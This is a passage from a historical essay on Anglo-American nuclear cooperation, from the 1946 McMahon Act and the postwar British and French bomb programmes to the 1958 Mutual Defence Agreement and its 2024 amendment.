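Congress was mainly arguing about who should run atomic energy at home. In October 1945 the administration's allies introduced a bill drafted by War Department lawyers. Many scientists attacked it because they feared that military officers would dominate the new atomic energy commission, and because breaking its secrecy rules could mean up to ten years in prison. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill that called for five full-time commissioners, with no exception for serving officers.

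McMahon's first version was also liberal about secrets. Its "Dissemination of Information" section would have had the government release information "with the utmost liberality", so far as the president's foreign and domestic policies allowed (quoted in Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). That wording would have left a president considerable room to treat Britain differently from other countries.

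On 16 February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September, and Canadian authorities had arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session of his committee with Byrnes, Groves and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI. Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal laboratory, had given Soviet agents information about the Manhattan Project. A British court later sent Nunn May to prison.

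Conservative members of Congress then toughened the bill, and its information section was renamed "Control of Information". The Senate passed it by voice vote. Some House members thought even the tougher version would give away the secret of the bomb, but the House passed it by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July. Truman signed it on 1 August.

### Restricted Data

The Act created a new legal category, Restricted Data, which covered all data on three subjects:

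- making or using atomic weapons;
- producing fissionable material, meaning chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- using fissionable material to produce power.

Information on these subjects was secret from the moment it existed, whoever had produced it, and lawyers later called it "born secret". It stayed secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would not harm national security. Under ordinary classification, a document becomes secret only when an official decides that it needs protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* describes the Act as continuing the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls".

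Congress made it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for any foreign nation. Brown notes that offenders could face death, but only if they meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. The words "any foreign nation" hurt Britain because they included allies. An American engineer who helped the British design a reactor would be giving a foreign nation an advantage.

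The Act, as reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), also made it unlawful to export fissionable material or to take part, "directly or indirectly", in producing it abroad. Uranium ore was regulated separately and could be traded under licence. Congress had banned nearly everything that Britain wanted from the United States, while still allowing the Commission to buy ore overseas.

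The Act contains no exception for wartime partners, partly because of the declaration of 15 November. Congress provided for sharing industrial information once there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive use, and Attlee had signed almost the same formula in front of congressional leaders. The legislators wrote into law what the three governments had promised in public, unaware of the different promise made in private a day later. An exception for Britain needed a sponsor, but the officials who knew of the private promise belonged to an administration that denied it covered plants.

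### Which explanation fits the dates?

British politicians later tended to blame Congress, but Truman had already refused help with plants on 20 April 1946, six weeks before the Senate voted. Attlee told the House of Commons in April 1954 that the Truman administration had been "fully prepared" to carry out its agreements and that the Senate had prevented it (Hansard, 1954). His own telegrams contradict this account, since he had protested at the time that the American government would neither make a new agreement nor honour the old ones. Congress's ignorance of the Quebec Agreement helps explain why the refusal became law with no exception, but it cannot explain the earlier refusal by officials who knew the agreement well.

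The spy cases are also only a partial explanation. Brown points out that Truman, Attlee and King already knew about the Canadian ring when they met in November 1945, and they promised full cooperation anyway. Arneson's account of why the committee failed does not mention spies either, though this is not conclusive, since American officials had an obvious reason not to tell the British directly that they were a security risk. But the cases had a clear effect on Congress. The news broke while senators were working on the bill, it involved a British scientist, and the bill's information section became much stricter afterwards.

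The struggle over civilian control explains why Congress was legislating and why Britain hardly figured in the debate. It does not explain the secrecy, because both the War Department's bill and McMahon's final version contained severe penalties. Britain would therefore probably have fared badly whichever side won.

Some people at the time thought the partnership had expired with the war, or with Roosevelt. In 1944 Roosevelt had favoured complete exchange with the British "after the war in all phases", according to notes in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial note*, and Truman had no such commitment. Makins, who had been joint secretary of the Combined Policy Committee and was by 1953 British ambassador in Washington, privately conceded the American case. MacArthur's *Points which UK May Raise at Bermuda regarding Atomic Energy Questions* records him telling a State Department official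 that wartime agreements were "obviously for the duration of hostilities". But Makins had a reason to play down the quarrel, because he was trying to stop Churchill from reopening it. His view fits the Quebec Agreement's rule on plants, which allowed exchange only to finish the bomb sooner, but not the Hyde Park note, in which Roosevelt promised collaboration after Japan's defeat. Truman's argument in April rested on the Quebec Agreement and, at least in the extracts he published, omitted the Hyde Park note.

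The partnership also survived Roosevelt's death at first. Truman's government asked for British consent before bombing Japan, and Truman renewed the promise of cooperation seven months after taking office. But he had no firsthand sense of what Roosevelt had meant by it.

The wish to keep the American lead best fits the executive's conduct. Truman's statement of October 1945 came before the spy scandal, the McMahon bill and the argument over Article 102. His officials then resisted sharing the one kind of knowledge that would let another country make its own fissile material, but they kept buying ore jointly. Roitto (2015), a dissertation on British atomic policy, concludes that the Americans were reluctant to continue and seem to have used "atomic diplomacy" against Britain to strengthen their post-war position. American officials could also have sincerely believed that a new plutonium plant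 in England would spoil negotiations over the international system they were proposing, under which the United States would eventually have scrapped its own bombs. This made little difference to Britain, because both motives led the Americans to refuse.

The break therefore had two successive causes. First, the administration declined to share plant technology for its own reasons, a policy that it or a later president could have reversed. Then Congress, alarmed by spies and unaware of any obligation, took that choice away from the president.

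### "There would have been no McMahon Act"

Churchill believed that the United States had stopped sharing because of a misunderstanding. On 8 January 1952, when he was prime minister again, he showed Senator McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British embassy in Washington. Churchill told the Commons two years later that McMahon had replied that if Congress had known of the document, "there would have been no MacMahon Act".

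Churchill is the only witness to that remark. According to Hansard, he gave its date and place in answer to a question on 14 April 1954, but McMahon had died in July 1952 and could not confirm it. Churchill also had reasons to repeat it, since he was blaming Attlee's government for losing the partnership and wanted Congress to relax the law. He was backing a history of wartime atomic cooperation for that purpose, as University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954* shows from Canadian files.

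There is better evidence for part of the story. Churchill also read out a public statement in which McMahon said that the nature of the wartime agreements "was not disclosed to me and my colleagues" when they wrote the law, and suggested "rethinking the entire situation". Churchill dated the statement to Britain's successful bomb test, but that took place in October 1952, after McMahon's death. McMahon must have been commenting on the plans for the test, and he did refer to the explosion as still to come, so the error affects the date more than the substance.

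McMahon's ignorance is well attested, but his reported regret rests on Churchill's word. It is unclear whether knowing about the Quebec Agreement would have changed the law. The congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy did not learn of the agreement until May 1947. Its members were furious that Britain had a veto over the American bomb and pressed Truman to get rid of the veto. If Congress had read the agreement in the spring of 1946, with the spy scandal in the newspapers, it might have made an exception for Britain, but it might equally have demanded that Truman repudiate the agreement.

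### The legal weakness of a secret executive agreement

Churchill insisted in 1954 that the Quebec Agreement was "solemn, formal, and official", but acknowledged that because it was secret, the question of ratifying it had never arisen in either country (Hansard, 13 April 1954). A president can make such an agreement alone, and it may bind the United States under international law, but it cannot authorise American officials to do what an Act of Congress forbids. Once the McMahon Act was in force, an official who gave Britain plant designs would have been committing a crime, even though Roosevelt had signed the Quebec Agreement.

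A treaty would not have been completely safe, because under American law a later statute also overrides an earlier treaty. But the Senate would have had to approve the treaty, so its members would have known about the obligation and would have had to break it deliberately. The Act itself would give way to a later international arrangement, but only if it was a treaty approved by the Senate or an agreement approved by Congress. The Quebec Agreement came too early to qualify, and no legislature had approved it.

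Secrecy also kept Britain from defending its interests. Churchill argued in 1954 that Attlee should have confronted the Americans with the agreement before the Act passed. Attlee replied that he had no reason to suspect that the administration had kept it from McMahon. McMahon had questioned Byrnes and Groves, who knew all about the agreement as chairman and joint secretary of the Combined Policy Committee. Herbert Morrison, who had been Attlee's deputy, asked whether Churchill thought the government should have "broken faith" and published a secret agreement without Washington's consent. Churchill had faced the same difficulty in 1951, when he asked Truman to let him publish it and gave way after Truman appealed to him not to.

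The Quebec Agreement remained formally in force until 7 January 1948, when a new arrangement replaced it. But the McMahon Act took effect on 1 January 1947, so for the last year American officials could not lawfully give Britain much of the information the agreement covered.

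## What did Britain and France do once they were shut out?

Both countries built their own nuclear bombs. Britain tested one in October 1952 and France in February 1960, and the United States later helped both. Losing American help made the British bomb slower and more expensive to build, but ministers had taken the first steps towards one before Congress passed the McMahon Act.

### Ministers choose a British bomb

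In August 1945 Attlee told his ministers that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb "on another great city". That December his atomic energy committee, GEN 75, authorised a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England. The British Academy's *Chronology* dates the decision to eight months before the McMahon Act.

In October 1946 Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, argued that Britain could not afford an enrichment plant, which would cost £30–40 million over five years. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, won the argument, supposedly saying, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." According to the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022), the line comes from Sir Michael Perrin, an official who quoted it on the BBC in 1982, and Bevin sounds more measured in the minutes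 of the ministers' meeting in January 1947.

At that meeting, on 8 January 1947, Attlee and five other ministers authorised research and development on atomic weapons. They met as GEN 163, a special committee that never met again. Dalton and Cripps did not attend.

British ministers' main motive for building a bomb was security. NATO was more than two years away, and Britain had no American guarantee against the Soviet Union. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, concluded that Britain had to make its own atomic deterrent if it wanted to be sure of having one. Ministers also hoped that nuclear research would help industry recover, and that a British programme might persuade the Americans to resume cooperation.

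Attlee also disliked depending on the United States. In November 1946 he cabled Bevin that the Americans should not think "we cannot get on without them". A month later, his atomic committee discussed the American plan for international control. According to the minutes quoted in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958* (Holmes, 2016), Britain would not "acquiesce in an American monopoly" if the plan failed.

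The McMahon Act strengthened an existing case for a British bomb. In November 1945, before the Act passed, Churchill said in Parliament that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody contradicted him.

### What the scientists remembered

William Penney, the blast expert from Los Alamos, had been running the government's Armament Research Department since January 1946. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, he learned of the decision to build a bomb only in May 1947, when he was asked to lead the weapon programme. He began assembling a team in June, and one of his first steps was writing a description of the American implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. The Nuclear Museum's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) calls the British bomb both an offshoot of the American programme and an independent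 project.

In September 1948 the British defence minister sent the Americans a list of subjects on which he wanted to exchange information. The list, now in the State Department's files, began with the metallurgy of plutonium and ways of shaping it for bombs. It also covered fuses that an enemy might interfere with, safety devices for aircraft, storage, transport and assembly at an air base, and how to protect people from radiation. Most of these subjects concern turning a design into a weapon that an air force can keep and use. British scientists had seen less of that work, or had left before the Americans did it.

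A year later British officials told the Americans that they could make and test a bomb with the resources and information they had. They were bargaining at the time and had reason to sound confident, but they were right. Churchill authorised a test soon after returning to office in 1951, and Penney's team exploded a device off north-west Australia on 3 October 1952. The Royal Air Force received its first atomic bomb, Blue Danube, at one of its bases in November 1953. The British Academy says the first operational Valiant bombers arrived at the same base in July 1956, more than ten years after ministers approved the Windscale reactor.

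Nobody can say exactly how much exclusion cost Britain, partly because Attlee's governments hid spending on the bomb from Parliament, but a comparison with the American programme gives a rough idea of the delay. The Americans took about two and a half years from when they started building factories in late 1942 to their first test. Britain took nearly seven years from approving its plutonium reactor to its first test. Exclusion probably explains only part of the difference of about four years, because post-war Britain had far less money and industry to spare and would have been slower even with American blueprints.

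The £30–40 million estimate for an enrichment plant is the best guide to what being shut out cost Britain in money, since the Americans already had such plants at Oak Ridge. The figure leaves out the American work on reactors and weapons that Britain also had to repeat. But it may overstate the loss, because Britain might have wanted its own enrichment plant even if the Americans had been willing to sell it uranium.

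### The modus vivendi of January 1948

The Americans resumed negotiations in late 1947 because they were short of uranium. Britain was receiving half of the new ore, more than it could use, and had stockpiled about 3,200 tons. An American official said that without a new arrangement, some of the Atomic Energy Commission's operations would have had to close.

Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett led the American side. The British Cabinet had ordered its negotiators not to ship "a single pound" of Britain's stockpile. Lovett's team argued that no Western country would be safe if American bomb production faltered. The British went home to consult and returned ready to give up ore.

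The two countries and Canada called the result a modus vivendi, a working arrangement short of a treaty. They cancelled nearly all their earlier atomic agreements, including the Quebec Agreement and the Hyde Park note, and changed the terms as follows:

| Subject | Earlier terms | From January 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb | Each needed the other's consent | No restriction |
| Telling other countries | Only by mutual consent | Only after "due prior consultation" |
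| Uranium from the Belgian Congo | Split equally | All to the United States in 1948 and 1949 |
| Information | A general promise of "full and effective cooperation" | Nine listed areas, so far as each country's law allowed |

Britain could keep about 2,000 tons of uranium, enough for its own programme to the end of 1949. That covered the first loads for two reactors, material being processed and a reserve. The United States could draw on the rest if American stocks ran low.

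The nine areas included health and safety, radioisotopes, the detection of distant nuclear explosions and the design of some reactors, but not weapons.

The three governments adopted the modus vivendi without signing it. Each declared that it intended to proceed on that basis, and the Combined Policy Committee recorded the text in its minutes. The British had proposed much the same method in April 1946, but the Americans had turned it down. This time Lovett's lawyers advised him that an informal, interim arrangement did not need Senate approval, and he told Congress's atomic energy committee that "this device seems to suit our book."

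Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, called the exchange of information "heavily loaded in our favor" and said the Americans would learn more than they gave. He had a reason to boast, because he was talking to legislators who had been furious about the British veto, but the uranium figures support him. Britain gave up ore that the Americans urgently needed and its say over the use of the atomic bomb, which it had exercised only once, to give its consent. In return, it was allowed to discuss a short list of subjects, which American law could narrow further.

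The British ambassador nonetheless welcomed "a new and hopeful chapter". His government expected the partnership to grow quickly as the British programme developed.

### A partnership that did not grow

By July 1948 Britain and the United States had not begun to cooperate on detecting distant explosions, which was the American defence establishment's responsibility. An American official regretted the delay, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948). Cooperation on reactors had started better. Three American specialists visited Britain that spring, and their chairman thanked the British for making so much information available.

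The visit also caused trouble when the specialists reported that Britain was making plutonium, apparently for weapons, and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, treated this as a discovery. This baffled Vannevar Bush. In *British Plutonium Production*, he reminded the Secretary of Defense that the uranium shares in the modus vivendi had allowed for two British plutonium reactors, and that nobody at the preparatory meetings had expected Britain to hold back from making bombs.

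Lovett also thought the news should change nothing. But the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948) record that he and his colleagues agreed not to propose any new areas of cooperation, though they would seriously consider a formal British request. They also discussed persuading Britain to keep any future bombs in Canada.

Two months later the British asked for the weapons information on their list. A Pentagon official had already warned Britain's scientific attaché in Washington that opinion was turning against wider exchange. The attaché and the ambassador advised against asking, but Attlee insisted. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, told the British it was a bad time to press for an answer.

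The official also asked whether Britain might make its weapons in Canada, which was further from Soviet bombers. The attaché replied that the British thought England just as safe, and that making the bomb there might help hold the Empire together.

Arneson later admitted that the United States had shared less under the modus vivendi than Britain wanted, and attributed this to the McMahon Act. The Act did prohibit sharing weapons information, but it does not explain why six months passed before anyone started work on detection, which the Americans had already agreed was lawful to discuss.

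### Klaus Fuchs and the end of the talks

Prospects improved in September 1949, when the three governments met in Washington to discuss a fuller partnership. They agreed on how much ore they could expect up to 1955 and found it would be enough for an expanded American programme as well as the British and Canadian ones. During the talks, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb.

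The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1949) show that the delegates then paused so their governments could decide what they wanted. The Canadian ambassador pointed out that the three countries were organising Western defence with nine other NATO members, including France, and would have to explain an exclusive atomic arrangement to them.

The talks had not produced an agreement when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950. Fuchs had fled Nazi Germany in 1933, become a British citizen and worked on the bomb in Britain and the United States. After the war he joined Harwell, the British atomic research centre. MI5, the British security service, had questioned him after American codebreakers found evidence of his spying in intercepted Soviet messages. He was sentenced to 14 years in prison on 1 March.

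The three governments suspended their talks when Fuchs was arrested. The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2020) nevertheless concludes that the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation. That is a fair judgement, partly because there was so little cooperation left to damage. The case ended the negotiations, but a fuller agreement would also have needed the approval of Congress, which might have refused it even without a spy scandal.

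Another spy on the British side was closer to the negotiations. Donald Maclean, a diplomat who served as British secretary of the Combined Policy Committee and helped draft the modus vivendi, was a Soviet agent who fled to Moscow in 1951. American spies had also passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, which somewhat weakened complaints about British security, but Britain was the country asking for secrets. Holmes argues that Britain tightened its vetting of officials partly to convince the Americans that it could keep secrets.

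### Cooperation on Soviet tests

Some nuclear cooperation continued out of public view. Goodman's *Spying on the Nuclear Bear* describes a partnership between 1945 and 1958 that used defectors, aerial reconnaissance and new kinds of espionage to find out what the Soviet Union was building. The Fuchs case had little effect on the partnership.

Detecting a distant test was one of the nine areas covered by the modus vivendi. Aircraft can collect radioactive dust carried on the wind, and chemists can use it to work out what sort of bomb exploded. Such evidence let Truman announce the first Soviet test 25 days after it happened, before Moscow had said anything.

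Read literally, the McMahon Act made even an American analyst's findings about a Soviet bomb Restricted Data. Listing detection as an agreed area gave officials some legal justification for sharing such findings. Goodman shows that officials also found ways round the legal limits.

This cooperation gave Britain a better idea of the threat it faced, and British scientists who studied Soviet bombs learned something about bombs in general. But it did not give Britain American weapon designs, production methods or plutonium. Penney dined with old Manhattan Project colleagues on his visits to the United States and may have learned a good deal from them, but the story comes from an anonymous source. Informal contacts evidently did not meet Britain's needs, since its government spent a decade trying to change American law.

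Intelligence officers did not share everything they had either. According to Goodman's *The Foundations of Anglo-American Intelligence Sharing* (2015), British officials hesitated in April 1946 to give the Americans a series of reports on Russia because sharing them would reveal how much effort Britain was putting into the subject.

### France builds a bomb without a partner

France had less to start from. Its scientists had led the field before the war, but only a few worked in the Montreal laboratory, and none took part in the British mission to Los Alamos. In 1944 Britain agreed to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for free use of French patents. Holmes writes that Britain dropped the arrangement after the Americans objected that it broke the Quebec Agreement. The modus vivendi later required the partners only to consult each other before sharing information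 with other countries, rather than get each other's consent, but this made little difference to France because neither partner wanted to help it.

American intelligence officers had been watching French nuclear research since the Manhattan Project, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Three presidents refused to cooperate with France because, according to Seed Daily, they worried about Charles de Gaulle's foreign policy and feared that a French bomb would make the two German states want their own. When Eisenhower met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in October 1957, they agreed not to help the French programme or actively hinder it.

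France tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, more than seven years after Britain's first test, and a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. France probably took longer partly because it lacked Los Alamos veterans, but it had also been under German occupation for most of the war.

Richard Nixon changed American policy after he took office in 1969. He concluded that the United States could not stop the French programme and would do better to use it as leverage. Tertrais's *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* identifies 1970 as the turning point.

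American law still prevented direct help with warheads, so American officials used "negative guidance". French scientists described their work, and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track. This could save the French months of work without giving them an American design. Nixon also ordered limited assistance to the French missile programme, according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. Both governments kept the arrangement quiet, and most of the details came out only when the United States declassified its documents decades later.

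Britain and France wanted different things from their bombs. De Gaulle's France held that a great nation should not put its ultimate trust in any other country. The British Academy finds almost no trace of that idea in British decisions, which were regularly motivated by a desire for influence with Washington. Britain therefore kept asking for American help, and got it by treaty in 1958, once it had shown that it could build advanced weapons alone.

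### Did exclusion limit the spread of the bomb?

Exclusion delayed the British and probably the French, and made both pay to repeat work the Americans had already done. The delay had some value to Washington, which had hoped to use its monopoly as leverage with Moscow. But the Soviet Union, helped by spies, ended that monopoly in 1949, three years before the British test.

Exclusion also weakened American influence. While Britain depended on American plants, Washington could have set conditions on what Britain built. By 1948 American officials were left wondering whether they could persuade the British to keep their bombs in Canada. Nixon decided to help France for a similar reason. Once a country was certain to have the weapon, refusing help would not prevent that, but offering it might give the United States some influence.

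Britain and France are poor evidence for how exclusion works in general, because both badly wanted a bomb and had the scientists and industry to make one. Sweden, by contrast, never built one. In 1948 it was applying for more American equipment useful in atomic research than any country except Canada. The State Department asked what Sweden's programme was for and was unwilling to exchange information, and the British planned to refuse it engineering details of reactors. These restrictions may have helped keep Sweden from building a bomb, but Swedish politicians also decided against one. Canada did not build a bomb either, although it had uranium, a reactor and wartime experience that Sweden lacked.

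## Why did nuclear sharing resume in 1958, and why has it lasted?

By the end of 1953 Britain had an atomic bomb in service, but it still wanted American weapon designs, enriched uranium and submarine reactors, which the McMahon Act barred the United States from providing. Congress relaxed the law slightly in 1954 and much further on 2 July 1958. The next day Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which remains in force. The US Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the United States has with any country.

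### The limited opening of 1954

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, thought the McMahon Act had been a mistake. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let his administration tell allies what they needed to know to plan their defences, train their forces and judge an enemy's nuclear weapons. Officials could now tell the British how big and heavy an American bomb was, so that British aircraft could be ready to carry one in wartime, but they still could not explain how to build it. The two governments signed an agreement on these terms in June 1955.

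They soon ran into the limits of the new law. In January 1956 the attorney general, Herbert Brownell, ruled that the administration could legally negotiate to share submarine reactor technology, but members of Congress's atomic energy committee objected. Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was also reluctant to help Britain. Relations became much worse that autumn, when Britain and France invaded Egypt to regain the Suez Canal and Eisenhower forced them to stop.

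### Sputnik and the Washington meeting

Harold Macmillan became prime minister in January 1957 and began repairing the alliance. He met Eisenhower in Bermuda in March and agreed to accept American Thor missiles at British bases. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans realised that a rocket that could launch a satellite might also carry a bomb to their cities.

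Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower six days later to propose closer cooperation. Shortly afterwards a fire broke out in a reactor at Windscale, where Britain made its plutonium. Macmillan played down the accident, partly because he feared that Congress would see it as a reason to refuse him American secrets.

Eisenhower and Macmillan met in Washington later that month, and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. They also set up joint groups of experts on warheads, nuclear materials, submarine propulsion and other subjects. Some American officials thought Eisenhower was being too generous. But he told Macmillan that about four applications of nuclear technology were too secret to share unless the Soviet Union already knew about them, and that it probably knew about two.

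Sputnik made Americans more willing to pool effort with an ally. Eisenhower also wanted a new law because his administration was moving towards a ban on nuclear tests, and Britain would find it much harder to stop testing if it could not learn from American results.

### The British hydrogen bomb

Meanwhile, Britain was testing hydrogen bombs in the Pacific. These weapons use an atomic explosion to make light nuclei fuse, and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Britain exploded its first two designs on 15 May and 19 June 1957, with yields equal to about 300,000 and 200,000 tons of TNT, but its scientists had hoped for a million.

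Norman Dombey and Eric Grove argued in 1992 that Britain had been bluffing about having a hydrogen bomb. The historian John Baylis counters that both devices were true hydrogen bombs with disappointing yields. Either way, Britain showed that it had a hydrogen bomb on 8 November 1957, with an explosion equivalent to about 1.8 million tons of TNT.

Eisenhower had made his promise two weeks before that test, so the test cannot have persuaded him. It helped Britain the following summer, when Congress limited the fullest sharing to allies that had made progress on nuclear weapons themselves.

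### "Substantial progress"

The condition is still law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, the government may exchange secret information about nuclear weapons with an ally only if:

- the ally "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons";
- it needs the information to improve its ability to design, develop or make them;
- it is contributing substantially to mutual defence under an international arrangement;
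- the president determines that sharing will promote American security without unreasonable risk.

Britain was the only ally that could meet the first condition in 1958, since France did not test a bomb until 1960. Within a year the United States signed narrower agreements with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey.

This rule reversed the approach of 1946, when Congress tried to keep the bomb from spreading by telling other countries nothing. Congress now offered the most help to a country that had already built one. Giving designs to Britain did not create another nuclear-armed country, and it spared both countries some duplicated work. Critics worried that other governments would see building their own bomb as the way to win American help. Baylis thinks it is very difficult to prove whether the change encouraged the spread of nuclear weapons.

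*Public Law 85-479* (1958) also required the president to submit any such agreement to Congress, whereas Roosevelt had kept the Quebec Agreement from it. Congress could block an agreement within 60 days by passing a resolution in both houses, though it shortened the period to 30 days for that first year. It let the British agreement through, and the treaty took effect on 4 August 1958.

### The leaders and the officials

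Baylis gives Eisenhower and Macmillan much of the credit for the agreement. But he argues that scientists, defence officials and intelligence officers in both countries were also important, because they had long favoured closer cooperation and knew what each side could offer. Some had known one another since the Manhattan Project, and others had worked together studying Soviet nuclear tests. After the agreement took effect, the president still had to approve each area of exchange, and these officials worked out which areas to propose.

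The evidence for their influence is better after July 1958 than before. Americans who had helped Britain earlier risked prosecution, so they had good reason to leave no record. Baylis therefore relies partly on interviews and private letters, many from British participants, to claim that the British had many American allies in the campaign to change the law. Many of these people had also wanted cooperation for years without getting it, so they probably needed a president who would take their case to Congress. But the president also needed people who could quickly turn a general promise into useful exchanges.

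The United States and Britain moved fast once US law allowed them to share nuclear weapons information. Their weapons experts met twice before the end of September 1958, and the Americans described nine of their weapons. When William Cook, who had led much of the British hydrogen bomb work, described Britain's latest devices, the Americans called a recess. Eric Younson, a British officer in the delegation, believed the Americans were surprised by how much Britain knew about boosting, which is adding a little fusion fuel to an atomic bomb to make it more powerful.

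Britain probably gained more from these first meetings than it gave. It adopted the American Mark 28 hydrogen bomb design and made its own version, Red Snow, modified to meet British safety rules.

### What the treaty allows

Under the 1958 agreement (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy*, 1959), the two governments decide jointly what information they need to exchange for defence planning, training, assessing enemies, delivery systems and military reactors. But for information on weapon design, the supplying country decides alone, after consulting the other, whether the recipient needs it to improve its weapons.

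Under Article I, each country shares only what it believes will promote its own security without unreasonable risk. The United States can therefore withhold a particular secret without breaking the treaty.

At first the United States offered only one piece of equipment, a submarine reactor with fuel for ten years. Britain put it in HMS Dreadnought, its first nuclear-powered submarine. In May 1959 the two governments added Article III bis, which also lets them trade materials for use in weapons. Britain could now exchange plutonium from its reactors for the additional enriched uranium it wanted. The United States may also supply weapon parts that contain no nuclear material, but neither country may give the other a complete weapon.

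Each country needs the other's permission to pass on what it receives to a third country, unless the supplier has already given that country the same information. This is much stricter than the 1948 modus vivendi, which required only consultation. The two governments can still agree to include a new partner. Under AUKUS, a partnership formed in 2021, Britain and the United States are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. Paul Carter, a British official, told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that this would be impossible without the Mutual Defence Agreement, because the submarine Britain is designing will contain American technology. A separate agreement between the three countries covers what Australia receives.

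The main terms have changed as follows:

| Subject | 1958 | After the 2024 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design information | Supplier decides whether the recipient needs it | Same rule |
| Materials for weapons | None | Plutonium, enriched uranium and other materials, with no end date |
| Naval reactors | One, sold by the United States to Britain | Reactors and parts for any naval vessel, in either direction |
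| Passing information to others | With the supplier's permission, unless it has already shared the same information | Same rule, but the supplier must also confirm that its own laws allow the transfer |
| Ending the exchange of information | One year's notice, effective after ten years and then every five | One year's notice at any time |
| Complete weapons | No transfer | No transfer |

### The working groups

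Much of the exchange takes place in joint working groups of scientists and engineers, known as JOWOGs, each covering one technical subject. Hansard's *Joint Working Groups* lists 16, on subjects including nuclear materials, warhead physics, computer codes and accident response. The groups held 181 meetings in 2001, two-thirds of them in the United States. In October 2000, specialists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) attended a meeting on warhead physics at Aldermaston, the main site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE).

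*US-UK nuclear weapons collaboration under the Mutual Defence Agreement* (Chamberlain, Butler and Andrews, 2004) collects further figures from answers to members of Parliament. In 2002, 313 AWE staff visited the United States and 485 people came to AWE in return. The British visitors went to 25 American sites, including weapons factories, military headquarters and private contractors. Ministers refused to give details of the scientific exchanges, citing national security, so outsiders cannot easily judge what either side learned.

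The laboratories also make their own arrangements within the treaty. At AWE in September 2024, a deputy director of Sandia and AWE's head of engineering signed a statement of intent on collaboration (Sandia Lab News, 2024).

### Skybolt and Polaris

Britain also came to rely on American missiles. In 1960 it gave up Blue Streak, a long-range missile it was developing, after Eisenhower agreed to sell it Skybolt, a missile that British bombers could launch in flight. Macmillan in turn let American missile submarines use Holy Loch, in Scotland. But Skybolt was expensive and failed its early tests, and late in 1962 John F. Kennedy's administration decided to cancel it.

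The decision threatened to leave Britain with warheads but no modern way of delivering them. Some American officials would have been content to let the British nuclear force decline, because they thought special treatment for Britain caused trouble with other allies. When Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau that December, he argued that Britain had relied on an American promise. Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris, a submarine-launched missile.

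Britain would build the submarines and the warheads itself. It would assign the force to NATO, but could take back control when "supreme national interests" were at stake. The two governments signed the Polaris Sales Agreement in April 1963 and extended it in the early 1980s to cover Trident, the missile Britain still uses.

The missile sale is legally separate from the Mutual Defence Agreement, and officials manage it through separate working groups, but each makes the other more useful. British scientists need American information to design a warhead that fits an American missile, and Britain would have little use for the missile without a warhead.

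### Renewals and the 2024 amendment

The two governments have amended the Mutual Defence Agreement ten times, according to the US Department of Energy. Most of the treaty never had an end date, but the provisions on trading materials did, and from the 1980s the governments renewed them every ten years. Parliament had few chances to discuss the renewals. In 1994 the Commons debate began at 1.56 a.m. and lasted less than an hour and a half, according to Chamberlain and colleagues. The 2014 renewal took effect on 17 December, two weeks before the provisions would have lapsed, as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2015) shows.

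In July 2024 the governments agreed to remove the end date. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) deletes the words "prior to December 31, 2024" throughout Article III bis. The governments also agreed to keep protecting shared secrets if the treaty ends, and to settle disputes only by talking to each other.

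The House of Lords International Agreements Committee questioned officials about the change that October (*Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement*, 2024). Joe Pitt-Rashid, a policy director at the Ministry of Defence, at first described much of the amendment as housekeeping, but withdrew the word after Lord Boateng pointed out that Parliament would lose its regular review. He also conceded that keeping the end date would not have been a great disadvantage. The committee asked the government to replace the lost review with a report to Parliament every ten years (UK Parliament, *UK's nuclear deterrence capabilities examined by Lords Committee*, 2024).

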